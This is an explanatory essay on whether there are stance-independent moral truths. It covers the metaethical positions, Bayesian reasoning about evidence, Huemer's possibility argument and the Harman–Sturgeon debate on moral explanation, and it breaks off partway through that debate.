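# Stance-independent moral truth and the evidence for and against it

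## What is a stance-independent moral truth, and what counts as evidence for one?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies the status of moral claims. It differs from ethics, the study of which acts are wrong, in examining what people are doing when they call an act wrong, whether anything makes the claim true, and how anyone could find out. Moral realism is a family of views on which some moral claims are true, and the most basic of these would be true whatever anyone thought, felt or wanted. Anti-realists deny this in several different ways.

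Philosophers disagree about what "realism" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it as requiring only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them get the facts right. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* keeps a stronger, traditional sense, in which the facts must also be objective. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, distinguished four theses that go by the name and found that they share nothing more definite than some kind of independence from people's attitudes or practices. "Realism" here has the stronger sense because the independence is much harder to find evidence for than the rest.

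### Stance-independence

A truth is stance-independent if it holds whatever anyone thinks about it. *Debate*, an essay defending realism on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example that a person has arms, and contrasts it with the claim that ice cream is tasty. Ice cream may be tasty to one person and not to another, and the one who dislikes it isn't mistaken. A diamond has properties of both kinds. If everyone believed it wasn't made of carbon, everyone would be wrong, but if everyone came to think a $1,000 diamond was worth less, it would be worth less.

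A stance is an attitude such as valuing, approving, wanting or believing. A truth is stance-independent if nobody's stance towards the matter makes it true. "Nobody" includes minds that do not exist. Suppose that lying is wrong because a perfectly informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it. There is no such observer, but the wrongness would still come from an attitude, so it would be stance-dependent. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, puts the condition roughly like this: a complete account of what the fact consists in need not mention any stance, actual or counterfactual. (Philosophers dispute whether the will of God would count as a stance.)

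A realist can agree with an opponent that the ideal observer would disapprove of all the wrong acts and no others, but they disagree about why. As FitzPatrick points out in *Ethical Realism*, realists think the observer counts as ideal because its verdicts match the correct standards, while their opponents think the standards are correct because the observer would endorse them. Showing that ideal judges would agree on a moral claim therefore does not settle whether its truth is stance-independent.

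Moral claims are mostly about creatures with minds, but it does not follow that moral truth depends on minds in the way the taste of ice cream does. In FitzPatrick's example, human trafficking causes suffering, which could not exist without minds. It is a further fact that causing such suffering makes an act wrong, and realists take this fact to be stance-independent. *Debate* gives a cruder example, a baby struck with a hammer. The blow may well be wrong because of what it does to the baby, including the baby's hating it, but this does not imply that the blow would be acceptable if the attacker, the onlookers and the whole of society approved.

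The same essay compares this with a school debating contest, where it is an objective fact who won even though the result depended on what the judges thought. The comparison is poor because the judges' verdict is itself a stance on who won, and it determines the winner. The result is therefore more like the diamond's price than the baby's pain.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can draw this line cleanly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every serious moral theory gives mental activity some role. Utilitarians appeal to happiness, Kant to the will, and John Rawls to a bargain among imaginary negotiators. If any role for minds disqualified a theory, there would be almost no realists. In 2018, Elizabeth Tropman proposed a narrower test, on which an act's moral status is objective as long as it does not depend only on someone's belief or attitude about that status,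 or on someone's attitude to the act. Utilitarianism passes because the happiness an act produces is not a judgment about the act, and because the act's status also depends on how much happiness the alternatives would have produced.

### Fundamental and derived moral facts

Attitudes to an act still clearly matter in some cases. If someone strongly prefers not to be hugged, that is a reason not to hug them. Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, handles such cases by restricting the realist's claim to the fundamental moral facts, which together with the non-moral facts determine all the others. Perhaps it is a fundamental truth that causing gratuitous harm is wrong. If a word is a vicious insult in a particular community, saying it there causes gratuitous harm and is therefore wrong. Without the linguistic convention that makes the word an insult,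 saying it would no longer be wrong for that reason, but causing gratuitous harm still would be wrong.

A gesture may be wrong to make in a country where it is an insult and harmless in one where it is a greeting. Realists and anti-realists both expect this kind of variation, so observing it is not evidence for either view.

Schechter's condition is a little stronger than stance-independence. It requires that the fundamental facts not depend on human minds, language or social practices at all, even in ways that do not involve anyone's endorsement. Most of the evidence bears on both conditions in the same way.

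### The positions

| Position | Are some moral claims true? | Are the fundamental ones stance-independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Yes | Yes, and they are natural facts |
| Robust realism | Yes | Yes, and they are not natural facts |
| Error theory | No | There are none |
| Expressivism | Not as descriptions of moral facts | There are none to describe |
| Relativism | Yes, relative to a person or group | Usually no |
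| Constructivism | Yes | No |

Naturalist realists think moral facts are facts the sciences can study. For instance, one might hold that being right is the same thing as producing the most happiness. Nobody could learn this from the meanings of the words, just as nobody learned that water is H2O from the meaning of "water".

Robust realists deny that moral properties are identical with natural ones or wholly grounded in them. Schechter, who admits to being tempted by the view, points out that on this account moral facts do not cause natural facts. This matters a great deal for evidence, because it means that moral facts do not cause people's moral beliefs.

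Error theorists agree with realists about what moral claims mean. They think people who call stealing wrong are trying to describe a property of stealing, but that nothing has this property, much as an atheist thinks people who talk about God's love are trying to describe something that doesn't exist. J. L. Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, argued that moral talk presupposes objective demands on conduct and that the world contains no such demands. Error theorists do not conclude that torture is permissible, because they think nothing has the property of being morally permissible either.

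Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes such as disapproval. On A. J. Ayer's early version, from 1936, to say that stealing money is wrong is to say "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval, which is neither true nor false. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn want to keep the word "true", and can do so by adopting a minimal theory of truth, on which saying "it is true that murder is wrong" adds nothing to saying that murder is wrong. They will even say that murder would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it, and mean this as another expression of disapproval. This makes it hard to tell them from realists by what they say. According to FitzPatrick, the remaining difference is that only expressivists can explain what it is to make a moral judgement without mentioning moral properties.

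Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to some person or group. Usually they also hold that the group's attitudes or customs make the claims true, and this second view makes them anti-realists. But someone could be both a relativist and a realist by believing that different duties bind different castes because the universe simply is that way.

Constructivists accept moral truth and say that a procedure of choice or reasoning produces it. Milo (1995), in *Contractarian Constructivism*, held that an act is wrong if and only if rational contractors, under suitably idealised conditions, would choose a social order that prohibits it. Before the contractors choose, there are no facts about which acts are wrong for them to discover. Christine Korsgaard called this sort of view "procedural realism", on which moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures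 for reaching them. She distinguished it from "substantive realism", on which the procedures are correct because they lead to answers that already existed (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*, 2011). Only substantive realism is realism in the sense used here.

Error theorists and old-fashioned expressivists deny that moral claims are true, while constructivists and most relativists deny only that their truth is stance-independent. This second position is compatible with much that people associate with realism. Constructivists can believe in moral knowledge, because people can know things that depend on attitudes, as a jeweller can know what a diamond is worth. They can also believe in a kind of objectivity. Hopster (2017) developed an account on which morality's objective features exist because of people's attitudes.

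### Three questions

Evidence might bear on whether there are any stance-independent moral truths, on which ones there are, or on whether people can know them. These are separate questions. Whether the number of stars is odd or even doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and nobody knows the answer. Similarly, a realist can be a complete sceptic, convinced that there are moral truths and that human beings have no means of finding them. The more independent the truths are, the easier it is to imagine everyone being wrong about them. Schechter divides robust realism into seven theses, two of which concern only whether people can know moral truths: that people's moral beliefs are true considerably more often than chance would predict, and that many of them are justified. Someone could give up both and still hold that the truths exist.

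Even an excellent argument that slavery is wrong would not by itself show that its wrongness is stance-independent. Error theorists have to reject the argument's conclusion, but constructivists, relativists and expressivists can all accept it and give their own account of what they have accepted. To support realism in particular, the argument would have to show that slavery would still be wrong even if no stance, however idealised, condemned it.

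### Weighing evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how much an observation should change confidence in a hypothesis. In the odds form stated in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, the odds on the hypothesis before the observation (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio equals the odds after it (the posterior odds). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

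Suppose a neighbour is as likely to be at home as away, so the prior odds are 1:1. Her lamp is on during 80% of the evenings she is at home and 40% of the evenings she is away. If the lamp is on tonight, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2, so the posterior odds are 2:1 and the probability that she is at home is 2/3. If the lamp were off, the ratio would be 0.2 divided by 0.6, and the probability would fall to 0.25. So if a lit lamp is evidence that she is at home, an unlit one must be evidence that she is away. The size of the shift depends on the ratio, so a lamp that was on 99% of evenings in both cases would be no evidence either way.

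The figure of 0.4 can be an average over quite different cases. Suppose the neighbour sets a timer on half of the evenings she is away, and that the lamp is lit with probability 0.8 on those evenings and stays dark on the others. The average over her evenings away is then 0.4. A lit lamp rules out "away without the timer" but doesn't help distinguish "at home" from "away with the timer". "Moral realism is false" similarly covers error theory, expressivism, relativism and constructivism, and an observation that is improbable on one of these views may be expected on another. The likelihood ratio for realism therefore depends on how probable the observation is on each of them, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand.

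The rule does not set the starting odds, which philosophers have long debated as a question about the burden of proof. David Brink wrote in 1989 that people should start from realism in metaethics and abandon it only if its commitments prove unacceptable. Schechter, though sympathetic to realism, denies that it is the default view, because moral truths as robust realists conceive of them appear to play no part in explaining why people believe what they do. People with very different starting odds can still agree on a likelihood ratio, and therefore on the factor by which a given observation should change their odds.

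New information can also lower confidence in a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. In *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, Kelp describes someone who believes that a surface is red because it looks red, and who then hears that a red light is shining on it. The surface may still be red, but it would look red under that light either way. Epistemologists call this kind of information an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. Kelp's example is a detective who has fingerprints and DNA against a suspect and then learns that the suspect has an ironclad alibi, which is a reason to think the suspect is innocent.

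The neighbour's lit lamp raised the probability that she is at home from 0.5 to 0.67. If a friend then reports seeing her board a plane this afternoon, the probability drops far below 0.5. If the friend instead reports that she now runs the lamp on a timer every evening, whether she is in or out, the lamp is equally likely to be lit either way. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1, and the probability returns to 0.5. An argument that people would have the same moral beliefs whether or not there were moral facts is like the report about the timer. If it succeeds, it cancels whatever support those beliefs gave to realism. Lowering confidence in realism below where it stood before anyone consulted those beliefs would take a further argument, showing that something about the world is less probable if realism is true than if it is false.

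## Can observation bear on such a truth at all?

Many moral questions depend partly on ordinary facts. Whether a nurse was wrong to leave a patient alone overnight depends on how ill the patient was, and the hospital's records are evidence about that. Fundamental moral truths do not vary with circumstances in this way. Most philosophers think that if causing gratuitous harm is wrong, it is necessarily wrong, meaning that it would have been wrong however the world had turned out. Standard probability theory gives necessary truths a probability of 1, so it seems that no observation could count as evidence for or against them.

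### Necessary truths and probability

A person's degrees of confidence are coherent if they do not commit the person to bets that would lose money in every possible state of the world. A necessary truth holds in every possible state, so anyone less than certain of it would accept a bet against it that could only lose. Coherence therefore seems to require a probability of 1 for every necessary truth and 0 for every necessary falsehood, and updating by Bayes' rule never moves a probability away from 0 or 1. If moral realism is itself necessarily true or necessarily false, it seems that no observation could change a coherent person's confidence in it.

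One reply is that probability here should measure what is possible for all a person knows. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that people are plainly more confident of some moral theories than of others. He prefers to speak of epistemic probabilities rather than confidence alone, since a Nazi's great confidence in his moral views is no excuse for acting on them. A claim about epistemic probability expresses a degree of confidence, but it can be mistaken even if the speaker really has that much confidence. For example, one ground for thinking it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley is the doctrine of double effect, on which intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it. If the doctrine turns out to be false, it becomes more probable that one ought to push him, but not certain, because there may be other grounds against it.

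Sepielli admits that if people can know all moral truths by reflection alone, it is hard to say which of them could serve as evidence for the rest, because evidence is usually easier to get at than what it supports. He suspects that some moral truths are harder to reach than others, but he doesn't work this out.

Garber gave a formal version of the reply in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He was addressing a problem from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by pointing out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Einstein was already certain of the oddity, so his confidence in the theory must have risen because he discovered that his equations implied it. But that implication is a mathematical fact, which a coherent reasoner would supposedly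 have been certain of all along.

Garber's solution was to assign probabilities only to the few sentences relevant to the problem, and to treat "the theory implies the result" as one of them, with no internal structure. The possible states are then all the combinations of true and false for these sentences, including some in which the theory does not imply the result, even if it really does. Suppose a scientist assigns a probability of 0.4 to a theory, 0.4 to the claim that it implies some known result, and 0.3 to both being true. When she learns that the implication holds, her probability for the theory rises to 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75.

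Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that this approach cannot solve the problem of old evidence, and that ordinary Bayesian theory can. The moral case needs only the more modest part of Garber's result, which is that a person can be uncertain of a necessary truth and still be coherent with respect to the possibilities they have not ruled out.

Mathematicians were reasoning in this way long before anyone formalised it. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the zeros outside one well-understood family lie on a single line. If the hypothesis is true, it is necessarily true. Riemann computed the first few zeros, and Alan Turing had verified 1,104 by 1950. *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to $3 \cdot 10^{12}$* (Platt and Trudgian, 2020) reported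 a rigorous check of the lowest 12,363,153,437,138, all of which were on the line. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026), a survey published in February, described such computations as overwhelming evidence. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the AI system Claude. Computer checks reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed it the next day.

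The computed zeros were evidence for the Riemann hypothesis because, if it had been false, one of them might have been off the line. The strength of that evidence depended on how likely an exception was to appear that early. If a false hypothesis had a 50% chance of failing among the zeros checked, finding no exception has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the chance was 1%, the ratio is about 1.01, however many trillions of zeros were checked. Mathematicians had reason to worry that an exception might appear only much later. As Connes recounts, the number of primes below *x* is smaller than a standard estimate of it, the logarithmic integral, for every value of *x* at which anyone has computed both. Yet in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the order reverses infinitely often. One later bound on where a reversal must occur is about 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>, far beyond any direct count.

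Some robust realists think science is the wrong way to investigate moral facts because its methods can detect only natural ones. Pölzler (2017), in *Can the empirical sciences contribute to the moral realism/anti-realism debate?*, responds with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone can find out that a number is prime by doing the calculation or by using a computer. The computer's result is empirical evidence because it rests on facts about physics and how the machine was built. Observation may therefore also bear on truths that people can know by pure reflection. But the result is evidence only because there is reason to think the computer gets arithmetic right, and engineers can test it on numbers whose factors they already know. Nobody has a similar list of agreed, independently reached answers for testing human moral judgement.

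### What realism predicts

Realism on its own implies almost nothing that anyone could observe, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which implied where the next zero would be. There could be stance-independent moral truths even in a universe without any living things. To predict anything about human beings, a realist needs an auxiliary assumption about how moral facts are connected to people or events.

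| Assumption added to realism | What to expect | What a realist can say if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| People can detect moral facts | Moral beliefs are right more often than chance, and people who are better informed and less biased move towards the same views | People detect moral facts badly, or detect only a few of them |
| Detecting moral facts motivates | People who come to see that an act is wrong become less willing to do it, even if they had no earlier desire that it would frustrate | Moral knowledge moves only people who already care about doing right |
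| Moral facts have effects | Some events have explanations that get worse if the moral facts are left out | Moral facts exist but cause nothing |

Most robust realists accept the last answer in the table. Gilbert Harman challenged realists to show that moral facts help explain what people observe, but only realists who give moral facts a causal role have to meet that challenge.

These expectations can also come true without supporting realism. Expressivists expect moral judgements to motivate too, since attitudes like disapproval do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-realism vs. Realism*, philosophers agree that moral judgement and motivation are closely connected, but some think the connection is necessary and others think it is only reliable. Someone who judged an act wrong but felt no reluctance to do it would be a counterexample to the first view but not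 to the second.

If realism and an auxiliary assumption together predict something that fails to happen, logic shows only that at least one of them is false. Rejecting the auxiliary can be good science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet close to the sun, but nobody found one, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong. A new auxiliary gains some credibility if it makes predictions of its own that come true. The claim that people detect moral facts badly would be more credible if it came with an account of which moral questions they get wrong and why.

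Probability theory shows how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in realism, and how much it should lower confidence in the auxiliary assumption that people can detect moral facts. Suppose realism starts with a probability of 0.5, and that if it is true, there is a 0.6 chance that people can detect moral facts. Suppose also that some pattern in people's moral beliefs would appear with probability 0.9 if they can detect moral facts, and with probability 0.3 in every other case. If the pattern fails to appear, the probability of realism falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. The probability that people can detect moral facts, given realism, falls much further, from 0.6 to about 0.18.

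A realist who had always thought detection unlikely would lose much less. With 0.1 in place of the 0.6, the missing pattern lowers the probability of realism only to about 0.48. But finding the pattern would raise it only to about 0.55, compared with 0.69 for the realist who was optimistic about detection. It would be inconsistent to count agreement as strong evidence for realism and then, when people disagree, to say that realism never implied they would know the moral facts.

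### Arguments from science

Pölzler divides science-based arguments about realism into two steps. The first is to argue that scientific data support an empirical hypothesis about morality. The second is to argue that realism or anti-realism implies or suggests that the hypothesis is true or false. Any auxiliary assumptions come in at the second step.

Jesse Prinz, for example, cites studies in which strong emotions accompany and influence moral judgements. He argues that emotions are always necessary for a moral judgement and are sometimes enough to produce one. He concludes that to judge an act wrong is to be disposed to have certain emotions towards it. This suggests that moral judgements do not represent objective facts.

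The first step can be challenged on the data. Joshua Greene and colleagues found that many judgements that most people would call moral are not accompanied by strong emotion. Prinz could reply that the disposition was there but inactive. Pölzler thinks this is unlikely, because at least some of the judgements seem to have been made in conditions where, on Prinz's own account, the emotion should have shown up. Another problem is that some philosophers think a judgement isn't moral unless it rests on reasons. On that view, a flash of disgust that makes someone say "that's wrong" has not produced a moral judgement, so counting it as one in an experiment assumes part of what the experiment was meant to show.

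Even with perfect data, the second step could fail. Philosophers disagree about whether emotions can represent the world, as fear might represent something as dangerous. If they can, a judgement made up of emotions could still be true or false, and Prinz's hypothesis would be compatible with realism. A realist could also accept that emotions cause moral judgements and ask whether those emotions are a good guide to moral facts.

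Surveys of what ordinary people think about morality have a different weakness. Jennifer Wright and colleagues asked people which sentences on a list were moral, and whether each sentence was true, false or just an opinion. This let the participants decide what counts as moral, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance. Pölzler nonetheless doubts that the questions measured belief in realism, and he warns that quick answers may not reflect what people mean by their words. If a better survey showed that nearly everyone means to describe objective facts, that would count against expressivism, but it would not help a realist against an error theorist, who expects the same result.

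Some philosophers think all such arguments break a rule, usually credited to David Hume, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. Pölzler replies that the rule bans only certain deductions. Most science-based arguments are meant to show that their conclusions are probable, and they usually include a premise about what people ought to believe, for instance that a belief is unjustified if the process that produced it doesn't depend on whether it is true. He thinks scientific evidence could bear on realism but has so far contributed only modestly, because many existing arguments rest on misreadings of the research, rely on disputed methods or fail to rule out other explanations.

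### How strange would moral facts be?

Even good evidence may not be enough if realism starts out very improbable. With prior odds of 1:20, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds only to 1:5. Mackie's best-known argument for error theory can be read as a case for low prior odds. He thought moral claims, as people ordinarily mean them, involve what he called "objective prescriptivity". A fact with this property would give people a reason to act whatever their desires or purposes. The fact that an umbrella will keep someone dry is a reason to carry it only if they want to stay dry, but the wrongness of cruelty is supposed to give even someone who enjoys cruelty a reason not to be cruel. Mackie thought nothing else in the world gives reasons in this way, and he doubted that moral facts do.

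Naturalist realists can reply that Mackie makes morality stranger than it needs to be. If being right is just producing the most happiness, there is nothing mysterious about it. But they must then explain why someone who doesn't care about other people's happiness should be moved by what is right. If they answer that such a person may have no reason to be moved, they avoid Mackie's argument, but many people will feel that they have left out the part of morality those people cared about.

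Robust realists more often reply by comparing moral truths to mathematical ones, which do not seem to be located anywhere or to cause anything. Few people reject arithmetic for that reason. This is a good answer to someone who rejects moral facts because they are not physical, but it does not answer Mackie, because the fact that 17 is prime does not prescribe any action.

Norms of logic and belief are closer to what he had in mind. Someone who believes that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale ought not to believe that Moby Dick isn't a mammal. A detective with overwhelming evidence of a suspect's guilt ought to believe it, even if she wants him to be innocent. If these are objective facts, then moral facts are not the only facts about what people ought to do or believe regardless of what they want.

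An error theorist can say that the detective has this reason only because she wants the truth, or because finding it is her job. The error theorist can also deny that there are objective reasons for belief. There would then be no objective reason to believe error theory, which is awkward, though the theory could still be true. How much the comparison should raise the probability of realism therefore depends on how confident one is that evidence gives people reasons for belief even if they do not care about the truth. Mackie's argument loses most of its force for anyone who is sure of this.

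### Huemer's argument from possibility

Huemer (2013) argues in *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism* that the prior odds of realism hardly matter, because if there is any chance that realism is true, then it is true. He uses "realism" to mean that some reasons for action do not derive from the agent's interests or desires, or from any observer's attitudes.

Huemer begins with what he calls the Probabilistic Reasons Principle. Suppose that knowing a claim is true would give a person a reason to act, and knowing it is false would give them no reason not to. Then any reason they have to believe the claim also gives them some reason to act. A man who likes firing his gun at random in the woods has a reason to stop if he might hit someone, even if he probably won't. A diner who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong has some reason not to order the lamb.

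Huemer then applies the principle to torturing babies for fun:

1. If people knew that this was objectively wrong, they would have a reason to avoid it.
2. If they knew that it was not objectively wrong, this would give them no reason to do it.
3. There is some reason to believe that it is objectively wrong.
4. So there is a reason to avoid it.

Nearly everyone accepts the conclusion that there is a reason to avoid torturing babies. Huemer makes the more ambitious claim that this reason is objective, and so there is at least one objective reason. He argues that neither the principle nor any of the three premises depends on anyone's interests, desires or attitudes, and that whatever follows from attitude-independent claims is attitude-independent too.

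The third premise needs more than the bare possibility that torture is wrong, because it is also possible that torturing babies is objectively required. Knowing that it was required would be a reason to do it, and knowing that it was not required would be no reason to refrain. If bare possibility were enough, the principle would therefore also yield a reason to torture babies. Huemer answers that people have an intuition that such torture is wrong, and no intuition or other apparent source of information in favour of it. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument rely on moral intuition having at least some weight as evidence.

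The principle is a claim about reasons, and someone who denies that objective reasons exist will deny that it is objectively true. Huemer accepts that this position is coherent but finds it unattractive. The principle covers reasons of every kind, including reasons for belief, so he thinks rejecting its objectivity means giving up much more than objective morality. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who was not persuaded by the comparison between moral norms and norms of belief.

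Huemer takes most seriously an objection from followers of Hume, who think all reasons depend on desires. They can say that the chance that there is a reason to do something matters only to people who want to do whatever they have most reason to do. Huemer asks them to imagine that God offers them a button and truthfully says that they have most reason to press it, for reasons they do not currently recognise. Pressing it seems rational, and Huemer concludes that rationality includes the aim of doing what one has most reason to do. But most people presumably want to act on good reasons, so a Humean can agree that they should press the button. The example works against the Humean only if pressing it would also be rational for someone without that desire, and a Humean will deny that.

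Huemer's conclusion also does not establish realism in the sense of stance-independence. He argues that attitude-independent premises lead to an attitude-independent conclusion, because if the conclusion depended on an attitude, it would be false without that attitude, and then one of the premises would have to be false too. This works for attitudes people actually have. But some constructivists think truths about reasons hold because any idealised agent would endorse them. Such truths would still hold if every actual attitude were removed, but they would be stance-dependent.

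Even if the argument succeeds, the reason it establishes may be very weak, as Huemer acknowledges, because its strength depends on how probable it is that anything is objectively wrong. It is also only what he calls a first-person reason, one that depends on the agent's evidence. In his example, a thirsty man has good grounds for thinking that a glass contains water, but it actually contains petrol. The man has a first-person reason to drink, even though nothing about the actual contents favours drinking them. People could likewise have a first-person reason to avoid torturing babies even if nothing were objectively wrong, as long as their evidence left open that it might be.

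## Do moral facts explain anything we observe?

Huemer's argument relied on the fact that torturing babies seems wrong to people. Gilbert Harman doubted that such reactions are evidence of anything except the psychology of the people who have them. In *Ethics and observation* (1977), he asked whether anyone can test a moral principle the way physicists test a theory.

People can test moral principles against imagined cases. One such principle is that if either five people or one person can live, one should always choose the five. In one case, a doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others who are less badly hurt. It seems right to save the five, as the principle implies. In another case, five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man who came in for routine tests could supply them all. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him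 up. Surely she should not, so the principle fails the test.

Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also do real ones. Harman argued that ethics has nothing equivalent.

### The proton and the cat

In Harman's best-known example, someone rounds a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. She can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Her seeing it depends on moral views she already held, but Harman doesn't treat this as an objection, because all observation depends on earlier beliefs. She could not see that children were burning a cat without knowing what children, cats and petrol are.

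He then describes a physicist looking into a cloud chamber, where charged particles leave visible trails of vapour. The physicist sees a trail and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought is evidence of a proton only if a proton is part of a reasonable explanation of why the physicist had it. If training and expectations would have produced the same thought anyway, it is evidence only about the physicist. In this case a proton is part of the explanation, because it caused the trail that reflected light into the physicist's eyes.

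The passer-by's judgement also has a cause outside her, the burning cat. But we seem to have the whole explanation once we know that she saw the cat and was brought up to hate cruelty. We do not also need to assume that burning the cat was wrong. Harman concludes that the truth of her judgement is irrelevant to explaining why she made it.

The word "observation" can hide the difference between what someone observes and the fact that she observes it. If the observation is *that burning the cat is wrong*, a moral principle explains it very well, because burning the cat causes unnecessary suffering and causing unnecessary suffering is wrong. But the principle doesn't seem to help explain *why an onlooker thinks it is wrong*. Physics does help explain why people make the observations they do, which is why those observations can support it. Harman considers whether the children might have burned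 the cat precisely because it was wrong, so that the wrongness helped to cause what the onlooker saw. He answers that the children's belief that it was wrong would explain why they did it, and they could have had that belief even if it was false.

If Harman is right, the passer-by would condemn the act whether or not there were any moral facts. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her judgement is no evidence for realism.

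### Superfluous or powerless?

Brenner's *Theism and Explanationist Defenses of Moral Realism* separates Harman's two complaints about moral facts. The first is that they are superfluous. If upbringing and psychology already explain a moral judgement, adding moral facts complicates the theory without explaining anything more. The second is that they seem powerless. A proton can disturb vapour, but wrongness doesn't seem able to affect someone's eyes or brain.

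Both complaints apply to events as well as beliefs. If people rise up against an unjust government, Harman would say that the non-moral conditions they lived under explain the revolt, and that injustice is not the sort of property that could cause one.

Most robust realists accept that moral facts have no causal power. David Enoch called them "abstract, causally inert" in *shameless realism goes robust*, an interview with Marshall. But Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, advises realists who reject naturalism to stay open to the possibility that moral properties have a causal role.

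Naturalist realists have an easier answer. If the wrongness of burning the cat is just the fact that it causes needless suffering, then explaining how the wrongness affects a passer-by is no harder than explaining how the suffering does. They still have to say what calling the suffering wrong adds to the explanation of her reaction.

Harman left room for this kind of view. He thought it was too strong to assume that there can be evidence for a claim only if the claim helps explain observations. Facts about the average American never explain anything about a particular American, but nobody doubts that these facts exist, because they are built out of facts about individuals. Similarly, science might explain colour vision using only surfaces, light and nerves. Things could still be yellow, but their being yellow would be nothing over and above those physical and psychological facts.

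Harman thought the case for moral facts was weaker than the case for either averages or colours. Nobody has a precise definition of rightness in natural terms, as we do for averages. Colours are hard to define too, but they make explanations simpler. It is much easier to say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue than to describe every wavelength involved. Harman could find no example where mentioning actual rightness or wrongness made an explanation of someone's moral judgement simpler or more accurate.

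Harman was not a sceptic, however. Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that Harman later defended a version of naturalism on which moral properties are identical with certain descriptive ones. His view was also a form of relativism.

### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people explain things by citing moral facts all the time. They say, for example, that Hitler ordered the murder of millions because he was morally depraved, or that a midshipman named Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of settlers trapped in the Sierra Nevada, failed to organise a proper search because he was "no damned good". Biographers routinely explain what people did by describing their virtues and vices.

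Sturgeon's most interesting example comes from history. Slavery was very old, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America, although there were slaves throughout the New World. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) quotes Sturgeon's explanation, which is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. He also thinks the American antislavery movement grew so much between the Revolution and the Civil War partly because slavery there became more oppressive.

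According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Sturgeon thinks Harman needs to show that explanations with moral facts in them are never better than their rivals. Showing that *some* explanation of our beliefs leaves out moral facts is not enough. We can also explain our experiences without mentioning physical objects, perhaps by supposing that we are dreaming, and Harman did not want to be a sceptic about physical objects.

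Sturgeon tests whether a fact is relevant to an explanation by asking what would have happened without it. If Hitler's depravity was irrelevant to what he did, he would have done the same things without being depraved, and we could have explained them just as well. Sturgeon finds this incredible, because a Hitler who was not depraved would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that led to his orders.

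The cat case passes the same test because of supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. Burning the cat is wrong because it is pointlessly cruel. For their act not to be wrong, the children would have had to do something else, such as pour water on the cat to clean its fur. The passer-by would not have condemned that, so if the act had not been wrong, she would not have judged it wrong.

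A judgement can fail this test. Suppose the passer-by hates children and assumes that any child having fun is misbehaving. She would also have condemned the children for washing the cat, so the wrongness of burning it would not explain her verdict. We usually have to observe people to find out whether their moral judgements depend on the moral facts in this way.

Harman could reply that we should instead imagine the petrol, the fire and the cat's pain staying the same, with only the wrongness missing, and ask whether the passer-by would still think the act was wrong. Sturgeon agrees that she might, but he says that physics does no better if we are allowed to suppose that our background theories are wildly mistaken. If trails in cloud chambers had nothing to do with protons, a physicist who believed that they did would still see a trail and think that a proton had gone by. So both moral and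 physical facts pass the test if we hold our background theories fixed, and both fail if we don't.

The two cases in this reply are not really alike. A physicist's theory predicts many things besides what physicists will think when they see a trail, such as how the trail will bend near a magnet. If the theory were badly wrong, some of these predictions would probably fail. But no prediction would fail if cruelty were not wrong and everything non-moral stayed the same.

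A realist can answer that an act could not be cruel without being wrong, because if cruelty is wrong, it is necessarily wrong. But an error theorist believes that cruel acts are not in fact wrong, and evidence for realism has to be more probable if realism is true than if a view like error theory is. Error theorists, like realists, expect people who were brought up to hate cruelty to condemn burning a cat and not to mind washing one. The difference between those reactions shows that moral judgements respond to cruelty, which both sides accept. For someone who already accepts that cruelty is wrong, a passer-by's reaction to children burning a cat is therefore evidence that the children did something wrong, but it does not help decide whether realism is true.

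### Does the test let in too much?

Some things pass Sturgeon's test without explaining anything. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *What's your evidence?* (2005), Donald shouts "Boo!" in a crowded room, which is rude, and a tape recorder picks it up. If Donald had not been rude, he would not have shouted, and there would be no "Boo!" on the tape. His rudeness passes the test even though the recorder responded only to the noise.

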